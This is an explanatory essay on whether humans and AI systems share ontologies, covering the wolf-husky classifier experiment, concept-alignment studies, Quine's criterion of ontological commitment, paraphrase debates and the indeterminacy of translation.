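# Shared ontologies and translation between humans and AI systems

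## What it means to share or translate an ontology

An ontology, broadly, is the set of things and kinds of thing that a speaker, a theory or a computer system takes the world to contain. Two people who talk about wolves, chairs and debts usually sort the world in much the same way, and their conversation depends on it. Large language models, programs that learn from vast collections of human writing to produce text, now answer questions in fluent English too. But a model and its user may apply a word to most of the same cases even though it corresponds to different categories in the user's thinking and in the model's workings. Philosophers argued about the human version of this problem for decades before such systems existed, considering speakers of unrelated languages and scientists of different centuries. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) extend the problem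 to AI systems, whose use of English they think is not enough to show that their words have the meanings people give them.

### Same word, different category

The standard illustration is a small experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, picked by hand so that the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. The classifier was a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) that used features from an early layer of a ready-made image-recognition network. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

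The researchers built the fault in on purpose to find out whether people would notice it, though later retellings, including that of Rane and colleagues, list the case beside real accidents. They showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's labels, eight of them correct. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow as a possible cue. When the researchers showed the same photographs again, along with the parts of each image that had led to the label, only three students still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment doesn't measure how often classifiers go wrong, especially current ones. It does give a concrete example of the puzzle, because the classifier's label matched the students' own word on eight of the ten photographs.

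Knowing roughly how a neural network works makes this gap easier to understand. A network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers that encode the input (the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence) enter a first layer of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a fixed rule to the total and passes the result on. The last layer gives the output. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next example, often millions of times. For a language model, the desired output is the next word of an existing text. Through training, the network develops internal representations between input and output without anyone writing the categories in. These representations are patterns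 of activity (in practice, long lists of numbers) that carry information the system uses. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), training a language model builds up the representations that help to predict the next word. *SEMASIA* (2026), a study of image models, adds that representations lose the surface form of the input, keep what the task requires and become more abstract from layer to layer.

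Training of this kind scores outputs, so two quite different internal categories that lead to the same outputs earn the same score. *SEMASIA* also notes that the need to communicate with other people shapes human categories, and that a network built for one task lacks this pressure. But human writing is full of human distinctions, and it is hard to see how a system could predict it well without learning many of them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to two signs that this happens. Researchers find a great deal of human-interpretable structure inside networks, and they can often graft parts of one network onto another. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence on common concepts is the default, at least to a large extent.

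Behavioural tests do not settle whether a person and a machine share a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. If a machine can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, a right answer is no longer good evidence that it understands. The paper tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and they gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. Yet after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, where guessing would get half wrong, and failed about 40 per cent of the tasks that asked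 them to produce or edit an example. Newer models have long since overtaken those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a model that fails to write a rhyme might understand rhyme as people do but be bad at producing one.

More recent models show a different kind of gap. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 293 abstract nouns and asked what properties, situations or associations each word brought to mind. They sorted the answers into sensory, emotional, social and purely verbal ones and compared the mix with that of human volunteers. No model's correlation with the human answers exceeded 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models' answers relied on word associations and contained little about feelings. But when the researchers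 asked for ratings of 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour or emotion, the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Neither result shows whether "justice" applies to the same things for a model as for a person, because what a word brings to mind and how it is rated on these dimensions are both different from what it applies to.

### Three uses of "ontology"

Writers on this question come from three fields, each of which uses the word "ontology" differently. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, including whether numbers exist as well as people and protons. Philosophers also speak of the ontology of a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* distinguishes what exists from what would have to exist for a theory to be true. A theory of witchcraft has witches in its ontology, even though witches don't exist. The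 American philosopher W. V. O. Quine proposed the best-known test for identifying what a theory requires to exist, which applies to theories written in logical notation.

In computer science, an ontology is something an engineer writes. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology (Definition)*, calls it an "explicit specification of a conceptualization", that is, a list of the classes, properties and relations for some domain, with definitions and rules for their consistent use. A hospital's ontology might contain patients, drugs and doses, and require that every dose be a dose of some drug, so that two programs can exchange records. Gruber adds that a program that supports the common vocabulary need not encode its own knowledge in those terms, as long as its inputs and outputs respect the definitions. Two programs can therefore share an ontology in this sense even if nothing inside them matches, which bears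 directly on language models.

In AI research, "ontology" often means the categories in an agent's model of its surroundings, whether or not anyone has written them down. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early example, uses "model" and "ontology" interchangeably and examines what happens to a goal when the model changes. A machine with a classical model of physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what the goal requires.

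The Alignment Forum post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* formalizes this kind of mismatch. A person's model has a set S of possible states of the world, a probability for each state, and a rule O that links states to observations. The machine's model has a different set of states, S′, with its own probabilities and its own rule O′. The two models share only the observations. Whether there is a cat in the room is a question about S, so a machine that reasons over S′ needs a map between S′ and S before it can answer. In its report on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes learning such a map between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty.

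A language model that uses "wolf" correctly in conversation meets the engineer's standard for a shared vocabulary. It shares an ontology in the AI researcher's sense if its internal states divide up animals as people do. Philosophers ask whether wolves form a real kind, independent of how anyone sorts animals, but answering that would not show what any particular system represents.

### Translating, interpreting and learning a language

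To translate is to express in one language what someone has said in another. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* (Sankey, 1991) treats translatability as a relation between languages, and understanding as a relation between a speaker and a language. An expression is translatable if the target language can form one with the same meaning, even if that takes a phrase in place of a single word. Understanding a language does not require a second language. Children learn their first language without translating it from another, and fluent bilinguals can follow a conversation in either language without converting it into the other.

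In 1983, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn distinguished interpretation from translation in reply to Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam (Melogno 2020). Putnam had objected that it is incoherent to call Galileo's notions untranslatable and then describe them at length. An interpreter, in Kuhn's sense, starts with utterances she doesn't understand and tries to work out what the speakers mean. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn holds that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, come to understand anything another language can express, but she does so by learning that language. She may become bilingual and still find no exact way to say in her first language what she can say in her second.

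Kuhn's examples come from old science. Parts of Aristotle's physics seem absurd to modern readers until they learn that the word translated as "motion" covers every change with two end points, not just change of place. This can be explained in English, so a single unfamiliar word is no great obstacle. Clusters of terms that are learned together are harder to translate. Students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, from worked examples and from laws that contain several of the new words, and very little from definitions.

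With machines, it is easy to mistake success at one of these activities for success at another. A model may have learnt English very well and still have internal categories with no English equivalent. A researcher who studies a classifier until she can predict its outputs has learnt its category, even if she cannot yet put it into words.

### Degrees of sharing

People who disagree about whether humans and machines can share an ontology sometimes mean different degrees of sharing. On the strictest reading, both sides' ontologies contain the same things and kinds, possibly under different labels. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a small example. It defines a concept as a relation between a symbol and a set of examples, and a sound translation as a map that links different symbols to the same objects, as with "red" and the Latin "rubrum".

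Full translatability requires less than a shared ontology. The two sides can have different basic kinds, as long as each can state everything the other can, even if it takes more words. A language without the word "mother" can still express the idea if it has "female" and "parent". Definitions like this may work in only one direction. For example, "parent" cannot be defined using only "female" and "mother".

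When two ontologies partially overlap, some categories match and others have no counterpart. Kuhn held that the vocabularies of different cultures and periods overlap "largely but never entirely". Rane and colleagues give an everyday example. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass holds more. Child and adult agree about glasses and juice, but the child lacks the adult's concept of volume, so they might struggle to agree on a fair share.

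In practice, two ontologies often need to overlap only enough for a given task. Two people can shop for apples together even if "apple" makes one think of a sweet red one and the other of a tart green one. Rane and colleagues set this kind of goal for AI, aiming for conversation with a machine that is functionally equivalent to conversation between people. *Constituting What Counts* likewise replaces the search for the one right ontology with an interface, where people decide which lasting objects there are and machines infer the events and processes that involve them.

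A toy example from de Blanc shows that whether a translation is good enough depends on the task. An agent has the goal of standing at the right-hand end of a corridor that its model divides into four places, and then discovers that there are five. De Blanc's program searched for the mapping under which each model best predicted the other's moves and sensations. In the best of ten runs, it matched the ends with the ends but split the middle place about evenly between two of the old ones. A goal that mentions only the right-hand end survives this translation, but a goal about the second place from the left would become imprecise. Whether two systems overlap enough for a task therefore depends on which categories they share as well as how many. They may share nearly every category except the one the task requires. Conversely, the wolf classifier was useless to a zoologist but would have worked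 for someone who wanted to find snowy photographs.

### Too many translations, or none

Two doubts about translation tend to be confused. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation holds that rival translation schemes can fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that, on this view, nothing objective decides which scheme is right, and the idea that each sentence has a unique meaning is an illusion. Quine's thesis therefore allows many correct translations, while the thesis of untranslatability holds that there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces failures of translation between theories to small groups of terms that are defined in terms of each other and sort objects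 into categories that cut across those of the other theory.

Quine's and Kuhn's views are easy to confuse because both deny that there is a single right translation. Kuhn thought most of Quine's arguments could support the opposite conclusion, that there are "often none at all". In his view, the arguments require us to give up either the traditional idea of meaning, as Quine did, or the assumption that anything one language can express, every other can too. Kuhn preferred to give up the assumption.

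Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability and the Indeterminacy of Translation*, argues that Kuhn's incommensurability thesis and Quine's indeterminacy thesis disagree about what facts there are for a translation to get right. If behaviour is the only evidence, the two theses contradict each other, because indeterminacy implies that many translations fit and incommensurability implies that none does. Kuhn's thesis requires facts about meaning that go beyond behaviour, because only then can a translation fit everything people say and still leave something out. Having to choose between two slightly inaccurate translations is likewise not a case of indeterminacy, though it looks like one, because they can be inaccurate only if there is a fact about what the original meant.

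Writers on AI do not always distinguish the lack of a translation from the lack of a way to choose among several. Wentworth and Lorell credit Quine with popularising the problem that two models can make identical predictions with radically different internal structures. But they go on to ask when one model's hidden variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's, and where no such function exists, the problem is the lack of a translation.

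"Wolf" was a bad translation of the wolf classifier's category, and ordinary English had a better one. If one student had guessed "snow" and another "pale background", a photograph of a husky on white sand would have decided between them. The classifier is therefore an example of neither Quine's problem, which is about rival translations that no observation could separate, nor Kuhn's, which is about terms that even a long English paraphrase would not translate exactly.

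## How to tell what a theory or system says exists

Comparing a person's ontology with a machine's requires knowing what each contains. Listing the nouns someone uses is not enough, because people talk about things they don't believe in, such as Pegasus or the average family, and take for granted things they never mention. Quine's 1948 essay "On What There Is" sets out a test for what a theory says exists, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the orthodox view in analytic philosophy. The test works on sentences in logical notation, so anything else, such as ordinary English or the inside of a neural network, has to be translated first.

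### Quine's criterion

A predicate is an expression such as "is a dog" or "is white" that is true of some things and false of others. A variable, usually written x, works like the pronoun "it". On its own, "x is white" is neither true nor false, because x doesn't stand for anything in particular. A quantifier turns it into a complete statement. The existential quantifier, ∃x, means "there is at least one thing x such that", so ∃x White(x) means that something is white. The universal quantifier, ∀x, means "every thing x is such that", so ∀x White(x) means that everything is white. A variable governed by a quantifier is called bound. The things a variable can stand for are its values, and together they make up the domain.

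A bound variable lets a speaker say that several observations are of the same object. Gibson's *Quine on Matters Ontological* quotes an example from Quine's later work in which a white cat is facing a dog and bristling. Four separate reports ("there's cat here", "there's white here", "there's dog-facing here", "there's bristling here") establish only that all four features are present in the scene. The white might belong to a fence. To say that a single thing is a cat, white, facing a dog and bristling, a speaker needs a variable that runs through all four predicates: ∃x(Cat(x) ∧ White(x) ∧ FacesDog(x) ∧ Bristles(x)), where ∧ means "and". She has then posited an object. A cat that lasted only a moment would be enough for this sentence, but not for "If a cat eats a spoiled fish and sickens, she will avoid fish thereafter", which needs the same cat at two different times.

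According to Quine's criterion, a theory (a set of sentences) is ontologically committed to the things that must be among the values of its bound variables for the theory to be true. A theory that contains ∃x Electron(x) is committed to electrons. The commitment is usually to a kind rather than to particular members of it. "There are dogs" would be true if every dog were a collie, and also if every dog were a spaniel, so it requires that there be dogs but not that there be dogs of either breed.

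The criterion identifies only what must exist for a theory to be true. A theory of witchcraft, for example, requires witches whether or not there are any. To find out what exists, Quine recommended putting the competing theories into logical notation, choosing the best one by scientific standards, including simplicity, and accepting whatever that theory requires. He chose the physics of his day with its mathematics, and so accepted physical objects and classes (collections treated as abstract objects). He later came to think that what a theory's variables range over is settled only relative to a background language.

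### Four sentences in logical notation

Philosophers call the rewriting of ordinary sentences in this notation regimentation. It shows how "Pegasus does not exist" can be true even though the sentence seems to need a Pegasus to describe. Quine replaced the name with a made-up predicate, "pegasizes", which is true of Pegasus if he exists and of nothing else. The sentence becomes ¬∃x Pegasizes(x), or "nothing pegasizes". This is true as long as no value of x is the winged horse, so it does not commit the speaker to his existence. "Socrates is wise" becomes ∃x(Socratizes(x) ∧ Wise(x)), which is true only if Socrates exists.

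In first-order logic, "Some dogs are white" becomes ∃x(Dog(x) ∧ White(x)). For this to be true, the values of x must include at least one white dog, but they need not include whiteness, because "white" appears only as a predicate. Realists about properties object that this test is biased against them, since they think nothing could be white unless whiteness existed. Quine's followers reply that anyone who believes in properties can say so by quantifying over them, as in "there are properties that all great leaders have in common".

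"There are primes above 100" has the same form as the sentence about dogs, ∃x(Prime(x) ∧ x > 100), but it is true only if the values of x include numbers. Quine accepted this consequence and held that "there is" has the same sense whether it introduces a brick house, a quark or a prime number, although the evidence differs. Someone who wants to use arithmetic without believing in numbers has to restate it in other terms or regard it as a useful fiction.

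If we translated "The average family has 2.4 children" into formal logic word for word, it would require the existence of a family with a fraction of a child. Speakers mean only that the number of children divided by the number of families is 2.4, so that a town of 1,000 families would have 2,400 children. This paraphrase requires families and children to exist, but no average family. It still mentions numbers, so a speaker who wanted to avoid those too would have to paraphrase it further.

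### Ontology and ideology

Quine distinguished a theory's ontology from its ideology, meaning the ideas it can express. The two can vary separately. Adding the predicate "is older than" to a theory of people lets us state many more facts about them but adds no new objects. A theory that implies there are elephants may well also require animals, even if it has no word for "animal".

In Quine's terms, the wolf classifier and the students who judged it differed mainly in ideology. They sorted the same photographs, but the predicate that best described the classifier's behaviour was closer to "has snow in it" than to "is a wolf". For De Blanc's machine, the ontology changed as well, because its new physics no longer had atoms as clearly defined objects. AI researchers use "ontology" for both differences. If we compared only the values of variables, we would miss the difference in ideology.

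### What a paraphrase achieves

Few paraphrases are as easy as the one for the average family. In their 1970 dialogue "Holes", David and Stephanie Lewis imagined a philosopher who believes only in material objects but wants to agree that there are holes in a piece of cheese. She can say that the cheese is perforated, but to say how many holes it has, she needs a separate predicate for each number, such as "seventeen-perforated". Even then she cannot easily say that there are as many holes in the cheese as crackers on the plate. She does better to take "hole" to refer to the material that lines a hole, since linings can be counted, but then she has trouble saying when two linings count as one hole.

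In 1958, William Alston argued that even a perfect paraphrase doesn't free us from commitment to the things the original sentence mentions. Suppose "the cheese is perforated" is true in the same circumstances as "there are holes in the cheese". Then the same things must exist for either to be true, and we could just as well conclude that calling the cheese perforated commits us to holes. If the two are true in different circumstances, the paraphrase doesn't show that anyone can use the original without believing in holes. Frank Jackson raised a related objection in 1980.

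Some philosophers use equivalences between sentences to argue that a sentence can require objects it doesn't seem to be about, a conclusion Quine would resist. "There are exactly as many forks as knives" seems to be about cutlery, but it is true if and only if "the number of forks is the number of knives" is true. Neo-Fregeans, who follow the logician Gottlob Frege in treating numbers as objects that number words name, conclude that both sentences require numbers to exist. A follower of Quine could use the same equivalence to argue that neither does.

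According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best reply to Alston is to stop claiming that a paraphrase uncovers the original sentence's real commitments. For Quine, a paraphrase only has to serve whichever purposes of the original are worth serving. A speaker who offers the ratio of children to families is replacing her earlier sentence with one she is prepared to defend, and her decision determines which of the two states her commitments. But this means that the ordinary sentence has no definite commitments of its own, and that somebody has to accept the paraphrase before we can hold them to it. When the sentence comes from a machine, it is not obvious who would have to accept the paraphrase.

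Theodore Sider has suggested doing without paraphrases. Someone who says how many moons Jupiter has may hold that facts about the bodies near Jupiter are enough to make her statement useful, even if she can't state those facts without mentioning numbers. She then doesn't have to find a paraphrase, but other people have no number-free sentence to examine.

### The trouble with "must"

By Quine's criterion, a theory is committed to whatever *must* be among the values of its variables for the theory to be true. But Quine distrusted talk of necessity and wanted the criterion to be extensional, depending only on which actual things each predicate is true of. On an extensional reading, a theory is committed to dogs if every domain that makes the theory true contains a dog.

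This criterion works for true theories but goes wrong for false ones. There are no centaurs, so no domain of actual things makes "there are centaurs" true. Every domain that makes the sentence true then trivially contains a unicorn, just as all the yachts of someone with no yachts are trivially blue. The sentence is therefore committed to centaurs, unicorns and everything else. Limiting the criterion to true theories would avoid this result but defeat its purpose, since philosophers want to know what a theory requires before they decide whether to believe it. Cartwright (1954), in *Ontology and the Theory of Meaning*, already called the criterion inadequate and proposed a direction for reformulating it.

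One repair is to define commitment in terms of words instead of things. A theory is committed to unicorns if the sentence "there are unicorns" follows from it by logic alone. This separates commitment to unicorns from commitment to centaurs, but what follows by logic alone doesn't depend on what predicates mean. A theory containing "there are elephants" is therefore not committed to animals unless it also includes the claim that elephants are animals. Worse, whether a theory is committed to elephants no longer depends on what "elephant" means.

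Another repair is to take "must" literally and consider every way the world could have been. "There are unicorns" is true only in possible worlds that contain unicorns, so it correctly counts as requiring unicorns. But many philosophers think that numbers exist in every possible world if they exist at all, in which case a theory about dogs would require numbers too. The usual fix is to consider parts of worlds as well. A part that contains dogs and no numbers still makes the theory of dogs true, so the theory does not require numbers. The repaired criterion gives sensible answers in most cases, but it relies on the notion of necessity that Quine had tried to avoid.

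Plural sentences raise a different problem. "Some critics admire only one another" means that there are some critics, none of whom admires themselves or anyone outside the group. The logician David Kaplan showed that no formula can express this using only "critic", "admires" and variables that stand for one individual at a time. We can express it with sets by saying that there is a non-empty set of critics, none of whom admires themselves or anyone outside the set. However, a remark about critics then requires the existence of a set, which is an abstract object.

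George Boolos argued in 1984 that the extra object is unnecessary. He held that a plural variable stands for several things at once, much as "they" does, and takes its values from the same domain as before. The sentence then requires only critics. Quine would not have accepted this extension of his notation, since he called a closely related logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". If Boolos is right, a list of the objects a theory requires can still leave something out. For example, a philosopher who denies that chairs exist may say that there are particles arranged in the shape of a chair. The only objects she is committed to are particles, but she is also committed to their being arranged that way, which is not a fact about any one of them.

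### Two rival accounts

"There are parents" also requires children, since nobody can be a parent without a child. Yet ∃x Parent(x) needs only a parent as a value of x. On an entailment account, a theory is committed to everything whose existence it entails, whether or not that thing is the value of a variable. A person therefore can't avoid commitment to ghosts by asserting only that everything in a certain book about ghosts is true, even though that sentence doesn't quantify over them.

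The drawback is that people who disagree about what exists will often disagree about what follows from what. A realist about properties thinks that "something swims" entails that there is such a thing as swimming, and her opponent denies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that entailment may correctly analyze what commitment is without providing a test that both sides could apply. The result also depends on which kind of entailment we use. If water is necessarily H₂O, in one sense an ancient text about water entails that hydrogen exists, but not if we count only what someone could work out by reasoning from the text. This narrower kind of entailment is more useful for comparing what two speakers think, because the broader kind would attribute a belief in hydrogen to the ancient author.

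On truthmaker accounts, a theory is committed to the things that make it true. If chairs are nothing more than particles in a certain arrangement, and only fundamental things can make sentences true, then "there are chairs" is committed to particles and not to chairs. This suits a philosopher who wants a short list of fundamental things, but it misses some of what a theory requires. If elephants necessarily have trunks, "there are elephants" requires trunks. But a trunk could exist without an elephant, so trunks don't make the sentence true and the account leaves them out. Truthmaker accounts are also a poor guide to whether two speakers share an ontology. If particles make true everything both speakers say, the speakers have the same commitments however differently they divide up furniture or animals. For that comparison, Quine's criterion at least counts chairs among the commitments of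 "there are chairs".

### A knowledge base written in logic

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules from which a program draws conclusions. When engineers write one in logic, Quine's criterion applies almost directly. The hospital rule that every dose is a dose of some drug becomes ∀x(Dose(x) → ∃y(Drug(y) ∧ Of(x, y))), where → means "if ... then". The rule alone doesn't require any doses or drugs to exist, because it is true if there are no doses. Once someone records a dose, the knowledge base requires at least one drug to exist.

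A system's sentences have no ontological commitments until they are interpreted. A program can draw the right conclusions from "Drug" while treating the word only as a string of characters. In a hospital's system, the engineers' documentation and the hospital's use of the records supply the interpretation. If the notation goes beyond standard logic, for example by including probabilities, someone also has to translate it into standard logic.

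Quine saw a further difficulty for small databases. If a ward has exactly three patients and the program has a name for each, "some patient has a fever" means only "Ann has a fever, or Bob has, or Cem has". The second sentence has no quantifier, so the criterion can't be applied to it. According to Gibson, Quine concluded that ontology is "emphatically meaningless" for a finite theory whose objects all have names. A hospital manager can still say that the database is about patients, but she says so in a wider language than the database's.

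Computer scientists use "ontological commitment" differently. In Gruber's sense, it is an agreement to use a shared vocabulary consistently, whatever a program stores internally. For example, the server and the players' programs in an online game can all be committed to an ontology of dragons, and engineers can check that they are, although nobody involved says that dragons exist. Conversely, two astronomers may both be committed to black holes in Quine's sense but be unable to read each other's data formats.

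### The text a language model produces

A language model's answers contain many quantifiers, but they are in ordinary English, and we have to decide which sentences make up the theory before we can apply the criterion. The same model may write a ghost story for one user and tell another that ghosts don't exist. If we put both into one theory, the theory contradicts itself. In standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the theory would be committed to everything. It would be more sensible to use a single answer that looks sincere, or the answers that stay the same across many phrasings of a question.

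We then have to regiment the chosen sentences, and an English sentence can often be regimented in more than one way. Suppose a model writes that there are three ways a treatment could fail. We could read this as quantifying over ways, as David Lewis did when he argued from "there are many ways things could have been" to the existence of other possible worlds. We could also replace it with three statements about what the treatment might do. Figures of speech cause similar trouble, since someone who says she has butterflies in her stomach is not committed to the existence of butterflies.

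Quine's procedure for a human author is to ask which paraphrase she accepts. A user can ask a model the same question and may well get a sensible reply, but the reply is more text, which might change with the wording of the question. From it we can work out what must exist for the longer text to be true. To attribute that commitment to the model itself, we would also have to show that the model accepts what it writes, in some sense beyond producing it, and that its words have meanings, which some philosophers dispute. We can still work out what the text would require if a person had written it, and that may be all that someone relying on the answer needs.

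### A network's internal states

The network's internals contain no sentences, and so no quantifiers or bound variables. Quine called the treatment of theories in other notations a problem of "foreign exchange". If we can translate them into standard logic, his criterion still applies. If we can't, he could say only that "exists" has a different use in them, if it has any.

For a network, the translation would have to begin by pairing patterns of activity with predicates. Suppose a researcher finds one pattern that occurs when there is a cat in the picture and another that occurs when there is something white. So far she has the equivalent of "there's cat here" and "there's white here". To say that the network is committed to the existence of a white cat, she would need to find something in it that links the two to a single object, as the bound variable does in Quine's example. She would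 also need to know when the network treats a cat as the same cat as before, because Quine held that we have no acceptable notion of a kind of object until we can say when objects of that kind are the same.

There is some reason to think such mechanisms exist. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) cites work suggesting that language models have internal states that track entities and their relations across a context. Culcu's own study classifies the assumptions in five influential machine learning papers. Three treat the structure of a network's representations as imposed by its design and training, and none treats it as existing independently in nature. One person classified only five papers, so the results are weak evidence of what researchers in the field assume, and those assumptions could be wrong.

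*Ontology, neural networks, and the social sciences* raises the question of whether networks that select their own features could spare social scientists from making contested assumptions about which social objects exist. But by Quine's standard, a system without quantifiers has undetermined commitments until someone translates it, which is different from being neutral about what exists. A researcher who reports its output as a forecast about institutions has written a sentence that quantifies over institutions.

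Šekrst and Skansi (2022) point out in *Machine learning and essentialism* that when people train a classifier on labelled examples, the categories come from the labels. The network's success therefore doesn't show that its categories belong to nature. A program that reliably tells dogs from cats has learnt a distinction people gave it, so it provides no independent evidence that dogs share an essence.

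Krzanowski and Polak (2022), in *The meta-ontology of AI systems with human-level intelligence*, try to describe a machine's commitments without relying on sentences. Meta-ontology is the study of what claims about existence mean and how to assess them. The paper sets Quine's version aside and builds on the work of the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who held that an AI system could cope with the world as people do only if its body, surroundings and actions shaped its thinking. The paper proposes four theses about hypothetical systems of this kind. First, the system is committed to the real world in which people live. Second, its ontology is correct if it agrees with that world, not with a theory. Third, the test of this agreement is whether the system acts successfully. Fourth, the ontology must keep up with a changing environment, so designers can't fix it in advance as a closed set of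 rules.

On this view, a system's ontology can be partial and suited to its job. A robot that tightens bolts needs a smaller ontology than one that delivers pizza across a city, and neither needs one that includes subatomic particles. This is a reasonable account of what a capable robot has to deal with, but it gives no way to identify the kinds of thing that a given robot recognises. Every such system would share a commitment to "the real world", so that commitment doesn't distinguish one system's ontology from another's, and success in action doesn't either. Two delivery robots might be equally good at avoiding pedestrians, although one represents each pedestrian as a single lasting thing and the other only as a series of momentary obstacles.

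## Why two good translations can disagree

The two delivery robots' behaviour left open how each represented a pedestrian. In chapter 2 of *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that a person's behaviour also leaves open what most of her sentences mean, and that nothing else settles it. He argued this by imagining a linguist who has to translate a language from scratch.

### Translating with no dictionary

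In what Quine calls radical translation, a linguist works without an interpreter and can observe only what happens around the speakers and how they respond. She lacks the similar-looking words that help a translator from Frisian into English, and the equivalents that grew up within a shared culture and help a translator from Hungarian.

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She won't learn much by waiting for more remarks, because people volunteer only one at a time. If the language has separate sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", she may never hear two of them on the same occasion, and never find out that speakers would call every rabbit an animal. So she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and see whether the speaker agrees.

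For this she needs to know which answers mean "yes" and "no". Suppose people answer her with "Evet" or "Yok". She can repeat a speaker's own statements back to him, and the word he usually replies with probably means "yes". This is another guess, which she will drop if it makes everything else too hard to translate.

She can then collect evidence about a sentence's stimulus meaning, which consists of all the sensory stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence and those that would prompt him to dissent. Quine counts stimulations, such as patterns of light on the eye, rather than rabbits, because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if the same stimulations would prompt the same answers from the speaker and the linguist.

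The match is never perfect. Local people might recognise a half-hidden rabbit by a kind of fly, unknown to the linguist, that hovers near rabbits. Quine thought no experiment could show whether the fly belongs to the meaning of "Gavagai" or is just something people know about rabbits, so the linguist must accept a close match. She gets the closest matches with observation sentences, to which nearly all speakers give the same answer when they see the same thing. "Red" is a very good example and "Rabbit" a fairly good one. "Bachelor" is a bad one, because whether a speaker assents on seeing a man's face depends on what he knows about the man.

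The linguist can also identify some logical words. An expression means "not" if adding it to any short sentence turns assent into dissent and vice versa. An expression means "and" if speakers assent to the combined sentence exactly when they assent to both parts. "All" and "some" are harder to identify because whether all rabbits are timid, for example, depends on which objects the word "rabbit" is true of. Stimulus meaning doesn't settle that, since anyone who sees a rabbit also sees parts of one.

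### Beyond the observation sentences

These methods leave most of the language untranslated. To go further, the linguist cuts what she hears into short recurring pieces, treats them as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine calls these pairings analytical hypotheses. Together they make up a translation manual, which gives an English version of every sentence the speakers could say. The manual has to fit the sentences she has already translated, but it also covers many that she can't check independently. It might translate something the whole community firmly believes as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". She can ask people about this, but she has to use the same manual to understand their answers.

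The linguist could instead learn the language as a child does. Once bilingual, she would know from her own case when to assent to the local equivalent of "Bachelor". Quine thought this would still not settle how to translate the more theoretical sentences. She would have to pair those by extending analogies between the two languages, and another bilingual could pair them differently while speaking each language exactly as she does.

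Quine's indeterminacy thesis is that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and nothing would make either one right. The manuals would translate countless sentences in ways that are not even loosely equivalent, and one translation of a sentence might be true and the other false.

Indeterminacy concerns what remains open after the linguist has made every possible observation. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, stresses that on Quine's view there is then nothing left to find out. The wolf classifier, by contrast, was a case of missing evidence, since one more photograph could have shown whether it responded to snow or to any pale background.

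Quine's thesis also claims more than that a sentence can have several good paraphrases. Bostrom argues that the rival translations must differ in their truth conditions, the circumstances in which they would be true. He gives the example of a French government report on sex crimes whose technical terms are translated into obscene English slang. This translation would be terrible even if every sentence kept its truth conditions, but in that case its difference from a sober translation would not support Quine's thesis.

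### The argument from above

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) explained that his example of whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to parts of rabbits concerned only what a term refers to, because "Gavagai" as a whole sentence has a settled translation. His thesis that translation is indeterminate therefore did not depend on the example, although many readers thought it did. His main argument for the thesis, which he called "pressing from above", starts from physics.

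The first premise of Quine's argument is that even all possible observations would not settle which physical theory is true. We can attach every observation sentence to every place and time, whether or not anyone was there to look, and each resulting statement is either true or false. Quine held that two theories could fit all of these facts and still contradict each other. In Newtonian physics, for example, one theory could say that the centre of mass of the solar system is at absolute rest, and another that it moves through space at a constant ten kilometres a second. Newton's laws predict the same observations in both cases.

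The next premise is that the evidence also fails to settle how to translate a theory. A linguist who translates a foreign physicist starts with his observation sentences and reaches his theoretical ones through analytical hypotheses. Her ultimate justification for those hypotheses is that the theory they attribute to him implies the right observation sentences. If theories A and B imply the same ones, she can attribute either to him. In the Newtonian case, the physicist might say, under one manual, that the centre of mass is at rest. Another manual might add ten kilometres a second, in a fixed direction, to every velocity he mentions. Relative velocities are the same under both manuals. But if we believe that the centre of mass is at rest, the physicist is right according to one manual and wrong according to the other.

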